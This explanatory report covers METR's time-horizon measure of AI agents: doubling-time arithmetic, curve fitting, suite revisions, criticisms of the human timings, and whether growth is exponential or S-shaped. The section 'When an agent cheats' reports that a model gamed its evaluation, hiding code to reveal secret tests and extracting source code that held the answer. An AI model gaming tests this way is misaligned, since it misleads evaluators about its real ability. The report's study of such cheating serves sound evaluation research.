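# Whether the exponential growth of AI agents' abilities can be extrapolated, and whether the pace could become unmanageable

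## The claim that AI agents improve exponentially, and what a projection assumes

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a browser, without a person directing each step. Since 2025, many AI forecasts have relied on the observation that the length of the tasks agents can complete has doubled every few months. Task length is measured by the time a skilled person needs for the same work. If the doubling continued for some more years, agents would handle projects that now take a person a month, and later a year. Researchers disagree about whether the record justifies extending the trend that far, and whether testing, security and law could keep up with progress at that pace.

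### Agents and the length of their tasks

An AI agent is built around a language model, which by itself only takes in text and produces more of it. Software called a scaffold passes the model's output to tools, returns the results to the model and repeats the process. To repair a faulty program, for example, an agent reads the code, changes a line, runs the program, reads the error message and tries again, until it submits an answer or reaches a limit on time or the amount of text.

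For years, researchers compared models by their scores on fixed tests, called benchmarks. Second Thoughts' newsletter article *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that these scores were poorly suited to tracking a long trend because models soon learn to ace each test, and scores on its harder successor can't be compared with the old ones.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, got round this by measuring every task by the time a skilled person takes to do it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) applied this scale to 170 tasks, most of them in software. Picking out the shell script among four file names takes a person three seconds. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and writing custom graphics-processor code to speed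 up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. From the agents' successes and failures, the researchers estimated each agent's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for the tasks the agent completes at a stated success rate, here 50%. A two-hour horizon describes how hard a task the agent can manage, not how long the agent runs. Agents typically work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

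GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had one of 59 minutes, or nearly eleven doublings in six years. Kwa and colleagues fitted a line through all the models and found that the horizon doubled every 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. The revised paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), gives 207 days. The best-known form of the claim that AI agents improve exponentially is this doubling about every seven months. Later estimates are shorter. In a 2026 account of METR's chart, The Indian Express put the recent pace at one doubling every three to four months.

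### Doubling time and the logarithmic scale

The doubling time is the time a quantity takes to double. Growth is exponential when the doubling time stays constant. Take an agent with a horizon of one hour, and let newer agents double that every seven months:

| Months passed | Horizon in hours | Doublings so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 14 | 4 | 2 |
| 21 | 8 | 3 |
| 28 | 16 | 4 |
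| 35 | 32 | 5 |

The middle column grows by larger amounts each time, by one hour in the first seven months and by sixteen in the last seven. On an ordinary chart, the early points are too close to zero to read easily, and the curve then rises steeply. The right-hand column grows by one each time, and a logarithmic scale in effect plots that column. It gives equal distances to equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 2 hours is as tall as the step from 16 to 32, and exponential growth becomes a straight line. In symbols, if H₀ is the starting horizon and d is the doubling time, the horizon after a time t is H₀ × 2^(t/d). Its base-2 logarithm is log₂ H₀ + t/d, a straight line with slope 1/d.

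A shorter doubling time makes the line steeper, and the difference compounds. A quantity that doubles every seven months grows to about 3.3 times its size in a year, while one that doubles every four months grows to eight times its size. The agents in the table go from one hour to 16 hours in 28 months. With a four-month doubling time, they would have reached 128 hours.

Equal steps on the chart represent equal ratios of human time, which need not correspond to equal gains in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps. People compare the chart with Moore's law, the long-running doubling of components on a computer chip. But Nguyen and Fithian point out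 that a time horizon, unlike a count of components, is a statistical estimate that depends on a model and a set of tasks.

### How a projection works

Projecting the trend means extending the straight line and reading off the date when it reaches a given horizon. Kwa and colleagues did this for a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. They started from o1, an OpenAI model from December 2024 with a horizon of 39 minutes. Going from 39 minutes to 167 hours is an increase by a factor of about 257, or eight doublings. For the illustration they used a doubling time of 218 days, so eight doublings take 4.8 years and end in late 2029.

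For forecasts of distant dates, an error in the slope of the trend line matters far more than an error in its height. In the same example, if o1's true horizon were half as long, one more doubling would make up for it and the date would slip by only 0.6 years, whereas if the true doubling time were twice as long, the date would slip by 4.8 years.

Kwa and colleagues used the whole trend since 2019 to derive an 80% interval of late 2028 to early 2031 for when agents reach the one-month horizon. Using only the 2024–2025 models, of which there were six, puts half the probability in 2027 and early 2028. Both ranges account for noise in the data, but not for the chance that the trend changes or does not carry over to real work. Kwa and colleagues attributed most of their uncertainty to these two possibilities. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), an economics paper on software vendors, extends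 the trend further, to a working year of 2,000 hours. It includes a similar caveat that the dates assume the fitted trend continues and do not forecast when products will replace one another.

### Five premises

Getting from the chart to the conclusion that progress could become unmanageable takes five premises.

- Past growth was exponential.
- The time horizon tracks an ability that matters outside the test.
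- The causes of the growth will continue.
- Agents at a given horizon would have a given effect on the world.
- People and institutions could not adapt in the time left.

The claim about past growth has the best support. METR found that an exponential trend fitted the data for models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight-line or hyperbolic one. Nguyen and Fithian criticize how METR computes time horizons but do not contest the exponential growth. A stricter check is to fit the trend to older models only and see whether later ones follow it. *The Customer Is the Builder* includes such a check but adds that passing it cannot validate a projection of future growth.

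It is much less clear whether the horizon tracks anything important. Every task in the 2025 study was scored automatically, and none required dealing with other people or agents. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for "messiness" on a 16-point scale, counting features of real work such as novelty or a scarce resource. The average was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Agents did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on them, which gives some support for generalising, though only within that narrow range. The best evidence would be horizons measured on work that people actually do. Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), using internal data from OpenAI and Google, that horizons on real research work are far shorter than the projections imply, and that the gap is widening.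 There is similar evidence from tasks that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The chart records only results, so adding points to it cannot show whether the causes of the trend will last. Judging that requires evidence about spending, the supply of computing power and what researchers are still finding. Kwa and colleagues wrote that training models specifically to act over many steps would probably speed up the trend, while limits on computing power would slow it. Automating AI research, the route to what forecasters call recursive self-improvement, would probably speed it up too. They also said the training gains of 2024 and 2025 might be a one-time boost. A post on the forum LessWrong, *metr time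 horizons now 10x year*, accepts the faster recent trend but predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027 for a similar reason: companies can raise their spending on reinforcement learning (training by reward for success) very quickly only while it is a small share of the total.

Kwa and colleagues chose a one-month horizon as a mark partly because new employees begin to justify their pay after about a month, so an agent that reached it might pick up the context of a job as a new hire does. METR is cautious about inferring effects from horizons. The workers it timed had no prior context for each task, much like freelancers, and on a handful of repairs to METR's own software, such outsiders took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If that ratio held generally, an eight-hour horizon would correspond to roughly 30 to 90 minutes of an insider's work. Faster, Please!'s *AI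 can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* takes a record horizon at face value but doubts that it will by itself persuade companies to give up control. To judge what a one-month horizon would do, it would help to know how firms' output and employment changed when agents reached earlier marks on the scale.

Whether society can adapt depends on how long testing, security repairs and legislation take, and whether these processes speed up under pressure. By the time a law that takes two years has passed, agents' horizons will be about eleven times longer if the doubling time is seven months, or 64 times longer if it is four. In a small example of the problem, METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks could no longer give reliable measurements above 16 hours. Six months later it published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues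 (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, still described the capabilities that bear on AI research as getting harder to measure. Companies and governments may also decide to slow development, which could change the growth rate itself. Nguyen and Fithian credit METR's chart with helping to set off the campaign for a slowdown.

Most commentators accept some of these premises and reject others. In 2025, Second Thoughts accepted the trend line but denied that it meant AI would be able to replace most workers within five years. Naam thinks the agents are impressive but the chart is misleading. There can still be reason to worry even if a premise fails, because a trend half as fast would still be too fast for an institution that needs ten years to respond.

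### The capabilities index

A capabilities index is an alternative to time horizon that combines a model's results on many tests into one score. The usual method, item-response theory, comes from educational testing. It uses the models' test results to estimate the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models together. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the best-known index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has its own version, the AECI. An index can draw on far more tests than METR's suite, but Nguyen and Fithian note that its points have no meaning outside the index, whereas anyone can picture an hour of work.

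Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converted the gain in index points from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview into 2.86 doublings of time horizon, which would raise a 12-hour horizon to 87 hours. The conversion assumes that the past relation between index points and doublings still holds well above 16 hours, where METR could not check it.

### Level, rate and acceleration

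Arguments about AI progress often fail to separate three questions: how able agents are now, how fast they are improving, and whether that rate is rising. On a logarithmic chart, these are the height of the line, its slope, and any upward bend. The kind and quality of the evidence differ for each question.

Estimates of a single model's time horizon can be very uncertain. The journalist Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The growth rate is more certain. If the tasks in the suite happen to be easy for AI systems, every model's horizon is overestimated, but the growth rate barely changes. Kwa and colleagues therefore trusted their estimate of the growth rate more than any single horizon.

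Acceleration is the hardest of the three to establish, partly because people also use the word for ordinary exponential growth, which adds more each month than the month before. Here, growth accelerates only if the doubling time gets shorter, and showing that takes measurements from at least three dates. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's agents completed 23% of such tasks without help in March 2026 and 46% in October. Those two figures give a level and an average rate of growth, but not whether the rate changed.

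An acceleration factor expresses such a change as the present rate of progress divided by the rate in an earlier period. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated the factor at 1.9 for Anthropic since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, in a report of 5 November 2026 that used the company's own index. At 1.9, a year brings about as much progress as two years did before. Whether the rate appears to have changed depends on which models are included. The blogger thezvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that with public models alone, one could still argue for a single step up at Mythos, a one-time gain with the rate otherwise unchanged. That argument became much harder to defend once METR included unreleased models.

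A total can also grow at an accelerating rate when none of its parts does. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd plotted the revenue of the leading AI companies on a logarithmic chart and got what looked like a straight line, but revenue grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8 times in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been multiplying by three to four each year and Anthropic's by ten, so as Anthropic's share of the total increased, the combined growth rate rose towards Anthropic's. Whether the industry has sped up depends on whether Anthropic can keep growing tenfold a year now that it is large.

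## How an agent's time horizon is measured

A time horizon combines how long people took on a set of tasks with how often an agent succeeded at the same tasks. METR's method for combining them is simple enough to work through by hand. The arithmetic shows why an error in one model's horizon has little effect on the long-run growth rate, and why a handful of tasks can determine the newest model's horizon.

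### Tasks and human times

The 2025 suite of 170 tasks had three parts. Kwa and colleagues wrote 66 single-step tasks, each taking a person between 1 and 30 seconds, to measure models from before 2023. Another 97 came mostly from HCAST, a collection of problems in programming, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning that take between a minute and about 30 hours. The remaining seven were machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench, each designed to take an expert about eight hours.

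An HCAST task consists of instructions, some starting files and a program that scores the result between 0 and 1. If a task allows partial scores, the researchers count any score that reaches a set threshold as a success. Related tasks form families, such as making crossword puzzles of different sizes. An agent that can make one crossword can often make another, so Kwa and colleagues gave each task in a large family less weight. They also checked that every task was possible by having at least one person complete it.

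METR paid professionals to do the tasks and timed their attempts. They had about five years of experience on average in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. Kwa and colleagues used the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of a task. This averages the times on a logarithmic scale, so one very slow person affects the result less than with an ordinary average. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half.

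When METR has no usable timing of how long a task takes people, it substitutes an estimate. This happens most often for the longest tasks, where timing people costs the most. After METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

### Fitting the curve

Next, METR runs each agent about eight times on every task, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes, and records each run as a pass or a fail. Success rates fall as tasks get longer, but not smoothly. An agent may fail a ten-minute task every time and pass a two-hour one. To get a single number out of this, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls from 100% for very short tasks to 0% for very long ones:

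success = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero, so the formula gives a 50% chance of success. The fitted values of h and b are those that make the agent's actual passes and fails most probable.

Suppose h is 60 minutes and b is 0.6. A 15-minute task is two halvings below the horizon, so log₂ 60 − log₂ 15 = 2, the exponent is −1.2, and the success rate is 77%. A four-hour task is two doublings above the horizon, and its success rate is 23%. The 80% horizon is the task length t at which the formula equals 0.8. At that length, b(log₂ h − log₂ t) equals the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 halvings, and 60 minutes halved 2.31 times is about 12 minutes.

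The ratio between the two horizons depends only on b. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons, which corresponds to a b of about 0.6. The gap was much wider for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gave 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, which is a ratio of almost 11, or a b of about 0.4.

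The 80% horizon is read off the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon, so it isn't a second, independent measurement. In a January 2026 note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) explained that two parameters are too few to fit the top and bottom of the curve separately, so an agent's 80% horizon can fall because it got better at hard tasks. If a new version of the earlier agent with a 60-minute horizon solves many more of the longest tasks, the fit might raise h to 120 minutes and lower b to 0.4. Its 80% horizon would then fall from 12 minutes to 11, even if it did no worse on any short task. The note proposes a more flexible curve. METR writes that it had kept the simple one partly because the 80% figure began as a robustness check and because it wanted people to be able to follow its methods.

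METR calculates the confidence interval around each horizon by bootstrapping. It randomly resamples its data, with repeats, at the level of task families, tasks and single runs, and refits the curve to each sample. The middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval. This is a reasonable guide to how much the horizon would change with a different set of similar tasks. But each task keeps the same recorded human time in every sample, so the interval doesn't account for any error in those times.

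### From horizons to a doubling time

The last step is to plot the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line through the models that set records. The line's slope gives the doubling time. In January 2026, METR did not re-measure some weaker models because they had been far from the frontier when they came out and were unlikely to change the trend.

These are the main points of the series, from Lee for the models up to February 2026 and from Faster, Please! for Claude Mythos Preview:

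| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | tested March 2026 | roughly 16 hours, at the edge of the suite |

From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 180-fold in 35 months, which is about 7.5 doublings, or one every 4.7 months. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and the doubling time would be 5.6 months at the low end and 3.5 months at the high end. If the calculation starts from GPT-5, which came only six months before Opus 4.6, the same interval allows a doubling time anywhere from about six weeks to eight months. A single noisy reading therefore has a limited effect on a growth rate measured over three years, but it makes a rate measured over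 six months close to useless.

### The revisions of January and March 2026

METR has revised the series twice since the original paper. In January 2026, it moved to a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, but the larger gain was in precision. On the old suite, the upper limit of that model's confidence interval was over 20 hours, more than four times the estimate. The Decoder reported that METR thought this was probably noise from too little data. METR said the extra tasks made the intervals for recent models significantly tighter. It attributed most of the changes in the horizons to the new tasks and to chance variation between runs, and a small part to new testing software.

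The doubling time since 2019 changed little, from 212 days to about 196. But the new estimates depend heavily on the period chosen. METR found a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. All these figures come from a single table, so the change of suite does not explain the difference between them.

The second revision fixed a mistake in the analysis. METR's fit includes regularisation, a penalty that keeps the parameters from taking extreme values. When an agent solves almost every task in the suite, its few failures provide little data on where its curve crosses 50%, so the penalty can move that point a long way. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing the mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less. METR's Joel Becker had told Lee that the estimate for Opus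 4.6 was about 14.5 hours, and METR's page later gave 12 hours, a 17% drop, which is consistent with the correction.

If Opus 4.6's time horizon is 12 hours rather than 14.5, the doubling time calculated from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 is 4.7 months rather than 4.5. The error therefore hardly affects the trend, though it matters a good deal for the claim that an agent can do a two-day task. METR treated the episode as an example of a wider problem: results become more sensitive to choices in the analysis as agents solve more of the suite.

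### Where the suite runs out

The fit can locate the 50% point only if an agent both passes and fails a fair number of tasks. Suppose a suite has five tasks that take people 30 hours each, and b is 0.6. An agent with a 16-hour horizon should solve 37% of them, or about two, and an agent with a 64-hour horizon should solve 66%, or about three. A difference of one task can easily come from luck, so five tasks are too few to distinguish the two agents. Running each task eight times helps less than it seems to, because an agent that finds the right approach to a task in one run often finds it in every run. If an agent solves all five tasks every time, the results put no upper limit on its horizon.

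This problem predates the newest models. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on LessWrong, pointed out that the leading agents of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. Since the topics of those tasks were public, a company could raise its model's horizon by training on similar problems, perhaps unintentionally. A reader replied that the case for exponential growth also rests on the previous six years of data and on similar trends in other datasets. That seems right about the trend, but it doesn't help determine whether one company's model is really ahead of another's.

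The 228 tasks also amount to fewer than 228 independent tests. They belong to about 80 families, according to a summary of *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, and an agent's results within a family tend to be correlated. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR said that most of the tasks used in the original calculation took people eight hours or less, and concluded that it had to build much longer ones.

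The suite had few tasks that were too hard for Claude Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member counted 19 software tasks in the suite with estimated human times above eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved four of them reliably, ten some of the time, and five never. Lee quotes Becker's estimate that adding or removing a single task could have changed the model's measured time horizon from 14.5 hours to eight or 20. This uncertainty matters much less for the trend than for the model's own result, because eight and 20 hours are only 1.3 doublings apart.

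The staff member argued from the same results that after ten more months of progress, agents would probably not still be failing half of all 24-hour tasks. The interval alone would not support this conclusion, but agents had also completed, though imperfectly, some very well-specified projects that would take a person weeks or months, such as writing a web browser or a compiler. Evidence from outside the suite can suggest that a horizon estimate is too low, but a few carefully specified projects can't determine its value, because nobody chose them as a sample of month-long work.

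Longer tasks would solve the statistical problem, but they are expensive. Lee calculates that timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it. Cost had also limited the original suite. Kwa told a contributor of tasks that his team had made about the smallest number that would give acceptable error bars.

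### When an agent cheats

A different problem arose in June 2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR tested before its release. METR (2026) detected cheating by this model more often than by any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. METR defines cheating as raising a score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests its program had to pass. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

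An evaluator can count a run in which the agent cheats as a failure, count it as a success or leave it out, and each choice gives a different horizon. Suppose an agent makes ten runs at ten-hour tasks. It cheats in four, and of the other six it solves three and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the cheating runs are left out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. With b at 0.6, those rates imply horizons of about 4, 10 and 27 hours.

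Each way of scoring a run in which the model cheated has a drawback. Counting the run as a failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved the task honestly without the shortcut. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving it out discards more data on hard tasks if the model mostly cheats when it is stuck. METR said that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating, and it did not consider the figures robust. It also thought that the wording of the prompts could affect how often a model cheats.

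Cheating can also distort comparisons over time. If newer models find more exploits and evaluators miss some of them, growth will look faster than it is. If evaluators catch nearly all the cheating and score it as failure, growth in what the models could do honestly will look slower than it is.

### The update of November 2026

In its update of 20 November 2026, METR tried to get past the 16-hour limit. Newsroom America reports that the update still scored a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human, but added tasks estimated to take humans far longer than those in the original suite. Kinniment and colleagues tested public models, so the update leaves out any that companies were using only internally.

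*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reported that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that task length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, a horizon grows about tenfold in a year. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is between the 89 and 131 days that METR had found in January for its two recent periods. The new figure therefore shows neither a speed-up nor a slowdown compared with January's.

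The reported growth rate can be checked roughly against the older series. Astra came out in September 2026, seven months after Claude Opus 4.6. If a working week means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the horizon grew from 12 to 40 hours in that time. That is 1.7 doublings, or about one every four months, which is close to the reported rate. However, the two horizons come from different suites, and the one for Opus 4.6 has a very wide interval.

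The longer tasks make the measurement depend more on estimates. If people have not done a task, someone has to estimate how long it would take them, and estimates for tasks of a week or more can be far off. Errors in these estimates also change the slope of the trend, because only the newest models' horizons depend on the longest tasks. Suppose the estimates for the new tasks were twice as long as the true times. Astra's horizon would then be 20 hours, not 40, and the average doubling time from GPT-4 to Astra would be 5.1 months instead of 4.6. The doubling time over the seven months between Opus 4.6 and Astra would be more than nine months instead of four. The long-run trend would change little, but anyone using the latest two models to judge whether progress had sped up would get the wrong answer.

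### Errors in the human times

Like the estimates, the measured times have problems. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the people METR timed were too few and too similar. METR recruited them mainly through its employees' professional networks. Witkin divides the 286 successful attempts by the 97 HCAST tasks and gets about three per task, many by the same people. He calls it unscientific to generalise from such a group to all software engineers.

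Small samples do less harm than Witkin suggests. If individual times typically differ from the true average by a factor of two, the geometric mean of three independent times is typically off by a factor of about 1.5. That is a large error for one task, but the curve uses many tasks, and errors in different directions largely cancel. They cancel much less at the long end, where there are only five measured tasks of eight hours or more.

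His point about the kind of people timed is harder to answer with statistics, because averaging does not remove a bias that everyone shares. The direction of the bias is also unclear. Graduates of top universities may work faster than the average engineer, which would make the recorded times too short and the agents' horizons too low. But they were also new to the code they worked on, which makes the times too long compared with those of someone who knows it well.

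Witkin also objects that METR paid people by the hour, at $50 to $100, so slower workers earned more. But METR also paid bonuses. By Witkin's account, everyone who succeeded got half the hourly rate multiplied by the task's average time in hours, and the fastest person also got the full hourly rate multiplied by that average. For a task with an average time of ten hours and a rate of $60, the fastest person, finishing in eight hours, would earn $480 in wages and $900 in bonuses, or $1,380. Someone who succeeded in 15 hours would earn $900 in wages and a $300 bonus, or $1,200. Anyone with a fair chance of being fastest therefore had a good reason to hurry, but people who thought they had no chance still gained by taking longer. Witkin's objection thus holds for some of the times but probably not for all of them.

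Leaving out failed attempts may be a bigger problem. On the very short tasks, people succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts, or 95%. On the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, they succeeded in only 286 of 558, or 51%. If the people who failed would have needed longer than those who succeeded, the recorded times are too short. The error would then probably grow with task length, because failures were far more common on the longer tasks.

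An error in the recorded task times changes the measured doubling time only if its proportion varies with task length. If recorded times fell short by a further 10% each time tasks doubled in length, they would be only about a third of the true times after the roughly ten doublings between one minute and 17 hours. A measured doubling time of 4 months would then correspond to a true one of 3.4 months. If recorded times instead became too long by a further 10% with each doubling, the true doubling time would be about 4.6 months. Even a large error leaves the growth exponential, provided that it builds up evenly.

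Errors in individual estimates can be much less orderly. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR's dataset lists the easy version of one of the contributor's tasks at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. One bad pair of numbers hardly affects a six-year trend, but it is more worrying among the suite's longest tasks, where a measured time horizon can depend on one or two tasks.

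A related difficulty is that tasks of the same length can differ greatly in how hard they are for an agent. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis on LessWrong, estimates that this makes METR's 80% horizons roughly ten times too long. Suppose an agent solves a typical two-hour task 80% of the time. Among other two-hour tasks, it might solve the easier half 95% of the time and the harder half 30%, for an average of 62.5%. Easier tasks can raise the average by at most 20 points, while harder ones can lower it by up to 80, so the agent averages 80% only on much shorter tasks. At a 50% success rate, the possible gains and losses are equal and roughly cancel out.

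In the reanalysis, correcting the tenfold error in the 80% horizons moved forecast dates by no more than about a year, because it shifts the whole line without changing its slope much.

The LessWrong reanalysis could not test whether the human completion times were biased. It lacked part of the raw data and treated the recorded times as exact, and it warned that this made its intervals too narrow and could matter a lot. If the recorded times are off in the same direction, and by more for longer tasks, a new statistical model of the agents' results cannot remove the bias. Checking for it would require timing a wider group of people on the long tasks and giving the slow ones enough time to finish.

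## Exponential, S-shaped or faster than exponential

Extrapolating from the wrong curve can make a projected date wrong by decades, or agents may never reach the projected level at all. METR's straight line on a logarithmic chart assumes exponential growth, but a curve that later levels off or steepens could also pass close to the same points.

### Three curves that start alike

Under exponential growth, the horizon at time t is H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d), where H₀ is the starting horizon and d is the time the first doubling takes.

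The usual S-curve, called logistic or sigmoid, has one more parameter, a ceiling L:

H(t) = L / (1 + (L/H₀ − 1) × 2^(−t/d))

Here d is the doubling time far below the ceiling. The S-curve's percentage growth rate is the exponential's multiplied by (1 − H/L), so at 1% of the ceiling it still grows 99% as fast as it would without a ceiling. Each month adds more hours than the last until the curve reaches its inflection point at half the ceiling, after which each month adds fewer.

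Growth is faster than exponential when the doubling time itself gets shorter. In a simple version, each doubling takes a fixed fraction r of the time the previous one took, so n doublings take

d × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

If each doubling takes 90% as long as the one before and the first takes four months, the second takes 3.6 months and the third 3.24. Infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months, so the horizon exceeds any finite length before then. Other faster-than-exponential curves steepen more gently and stay finite at every date.

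The table below starts all three curves at one hour and sets d to four months. The S-curve has a ceiling of 100 hours, and r is 0.9.

| Months | S-curve (hours) | Exponential (hours) | Faster than exponential (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 3.9 | 4 | 4.3 |
| 12 | 7.5 | 8 | 10 |
| 16 | 14 | 16 | 29 |
| 24 | 39 | 64 | 415 |
| 32 | 72 | 256 | about 39,700 |

After a year, the three curves are at 7.5, 8 and 10 hours. METR's intervals have historically extended by a factor of about two in each direction, so no single measurement could distinguish the curves. After two years, the highest is more than ten times the lowest.

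Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to calling AI progress exponential. Saying that ability is growing exponentially or levelling off requires a scale on which every unit represents the same amount of improvement, as every degree Celsius represents the same rise in temperature. Lewis argues that no such scale exists for AI ability, because tests can rank models but can't show how much better one is than another. His objection is stronger against claims about ability in general than against a projection of when agents will complete half of a set of month-long tasks, which concerns those tasks and the hours people need for them.

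### The case for an S-curve

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued from METR's data that growth might already be slowing. They used the 15 models that METR counted as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They reported that Kwa and colleagues had also considered a sigmoid and placed its inflection point far in the future. The sigmoid that Ge and colleagues fitted had its inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

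This result depends a lot on how Ge and colleagues measured error. METR fits its line to the logarithm of the horizon, so missing by a factor of two counts the same for GPT-2 as for GPT-5. Ge and colleagues fitted their sigmoid to the horizon itself, so missing GPT-5's 138 minutes by a tenth (an error of 14 minutes) counts more than tripling GPT-4's five minutes (an error of 10 minutes). The few models from 2025 therefore almost entirely determine the curve's shape, and the doublings of the previous six years hardly affect it. On this measure, the sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues concede that this comparison is unfair, because METR's curve was not designed to minimise that error.

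Later models can be used to test the sigmoid. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, so the ceiling would be about twice the horizon around June 2025. On METR's enlarged suite, OpenAI's o3 from April 2025 had a horizon of 121 minutes and GPT-5 from August had one of 214 minutes, which implies a ceiling between four and seven hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, although its interval extends down to 5.3 hours. For Claude Mythos Preview, tested in March, METR's interval was 8.5 to 55 hours, entirely above the implied ceiling.

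Ge and colleagues also suggested that growth might be linear. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August, the horizon rose by about 28 minutes a month. At that pace it would have reached seven hours by March 2026, which is also below the bottom of the interval for Mythos Preview.

Their other model is more interesting because it explains why growth might look exponential and then stop. It splits an agent's horizon into two parts:

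horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base ability comes from a model's size, data and general training. Reasoning ability comes from training a model to work through a problem in writing before it answers, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024. Each part follows its own sigmoid, and the constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. Ge and colleagues multiply the parts because reasoning is of little use without a strong base model. Their fit puts the inflection point of base ability at 21 November 2024 and that of reasoning at 6 June 2026. On this account, base ability was already slowing when reasoning became the main source of growth, and this shift kept the total rising at an apparently steady rate.

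They also proved a general result about multiplying several sigmoids whose inflection points are evenly spaced. With four sigmoids, the logarithm of the product first rises with a slope of about 4. The slope falls by about 1 after each inflection point, and the product levels off after the last. Doubling times should therefore lengthen if the set of technologies is fixed. But METR has found shorter doubling times for recent models than for the whole period since 2019. The theory fits this finding only if new technologies joined the set along the way, as reasoning did.

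The two-part model is harder to test than the single sigmoid because it gives similar values to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026. After that, it allows little further growth, because the reasoning part has reached half its maximum and can at most double, and the base part is long past its inflection point. Extending METR's older trend from GPT-5 gives a horizon of about seven hours in July 2026, so the model should level off at around 15 hours, or somewhat more if base ability can still grow. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, has a reported horizon of a working week, which is far above that level. But if the estimated human times behind that figure were twice the true ones, the model would be only slightly wrong.

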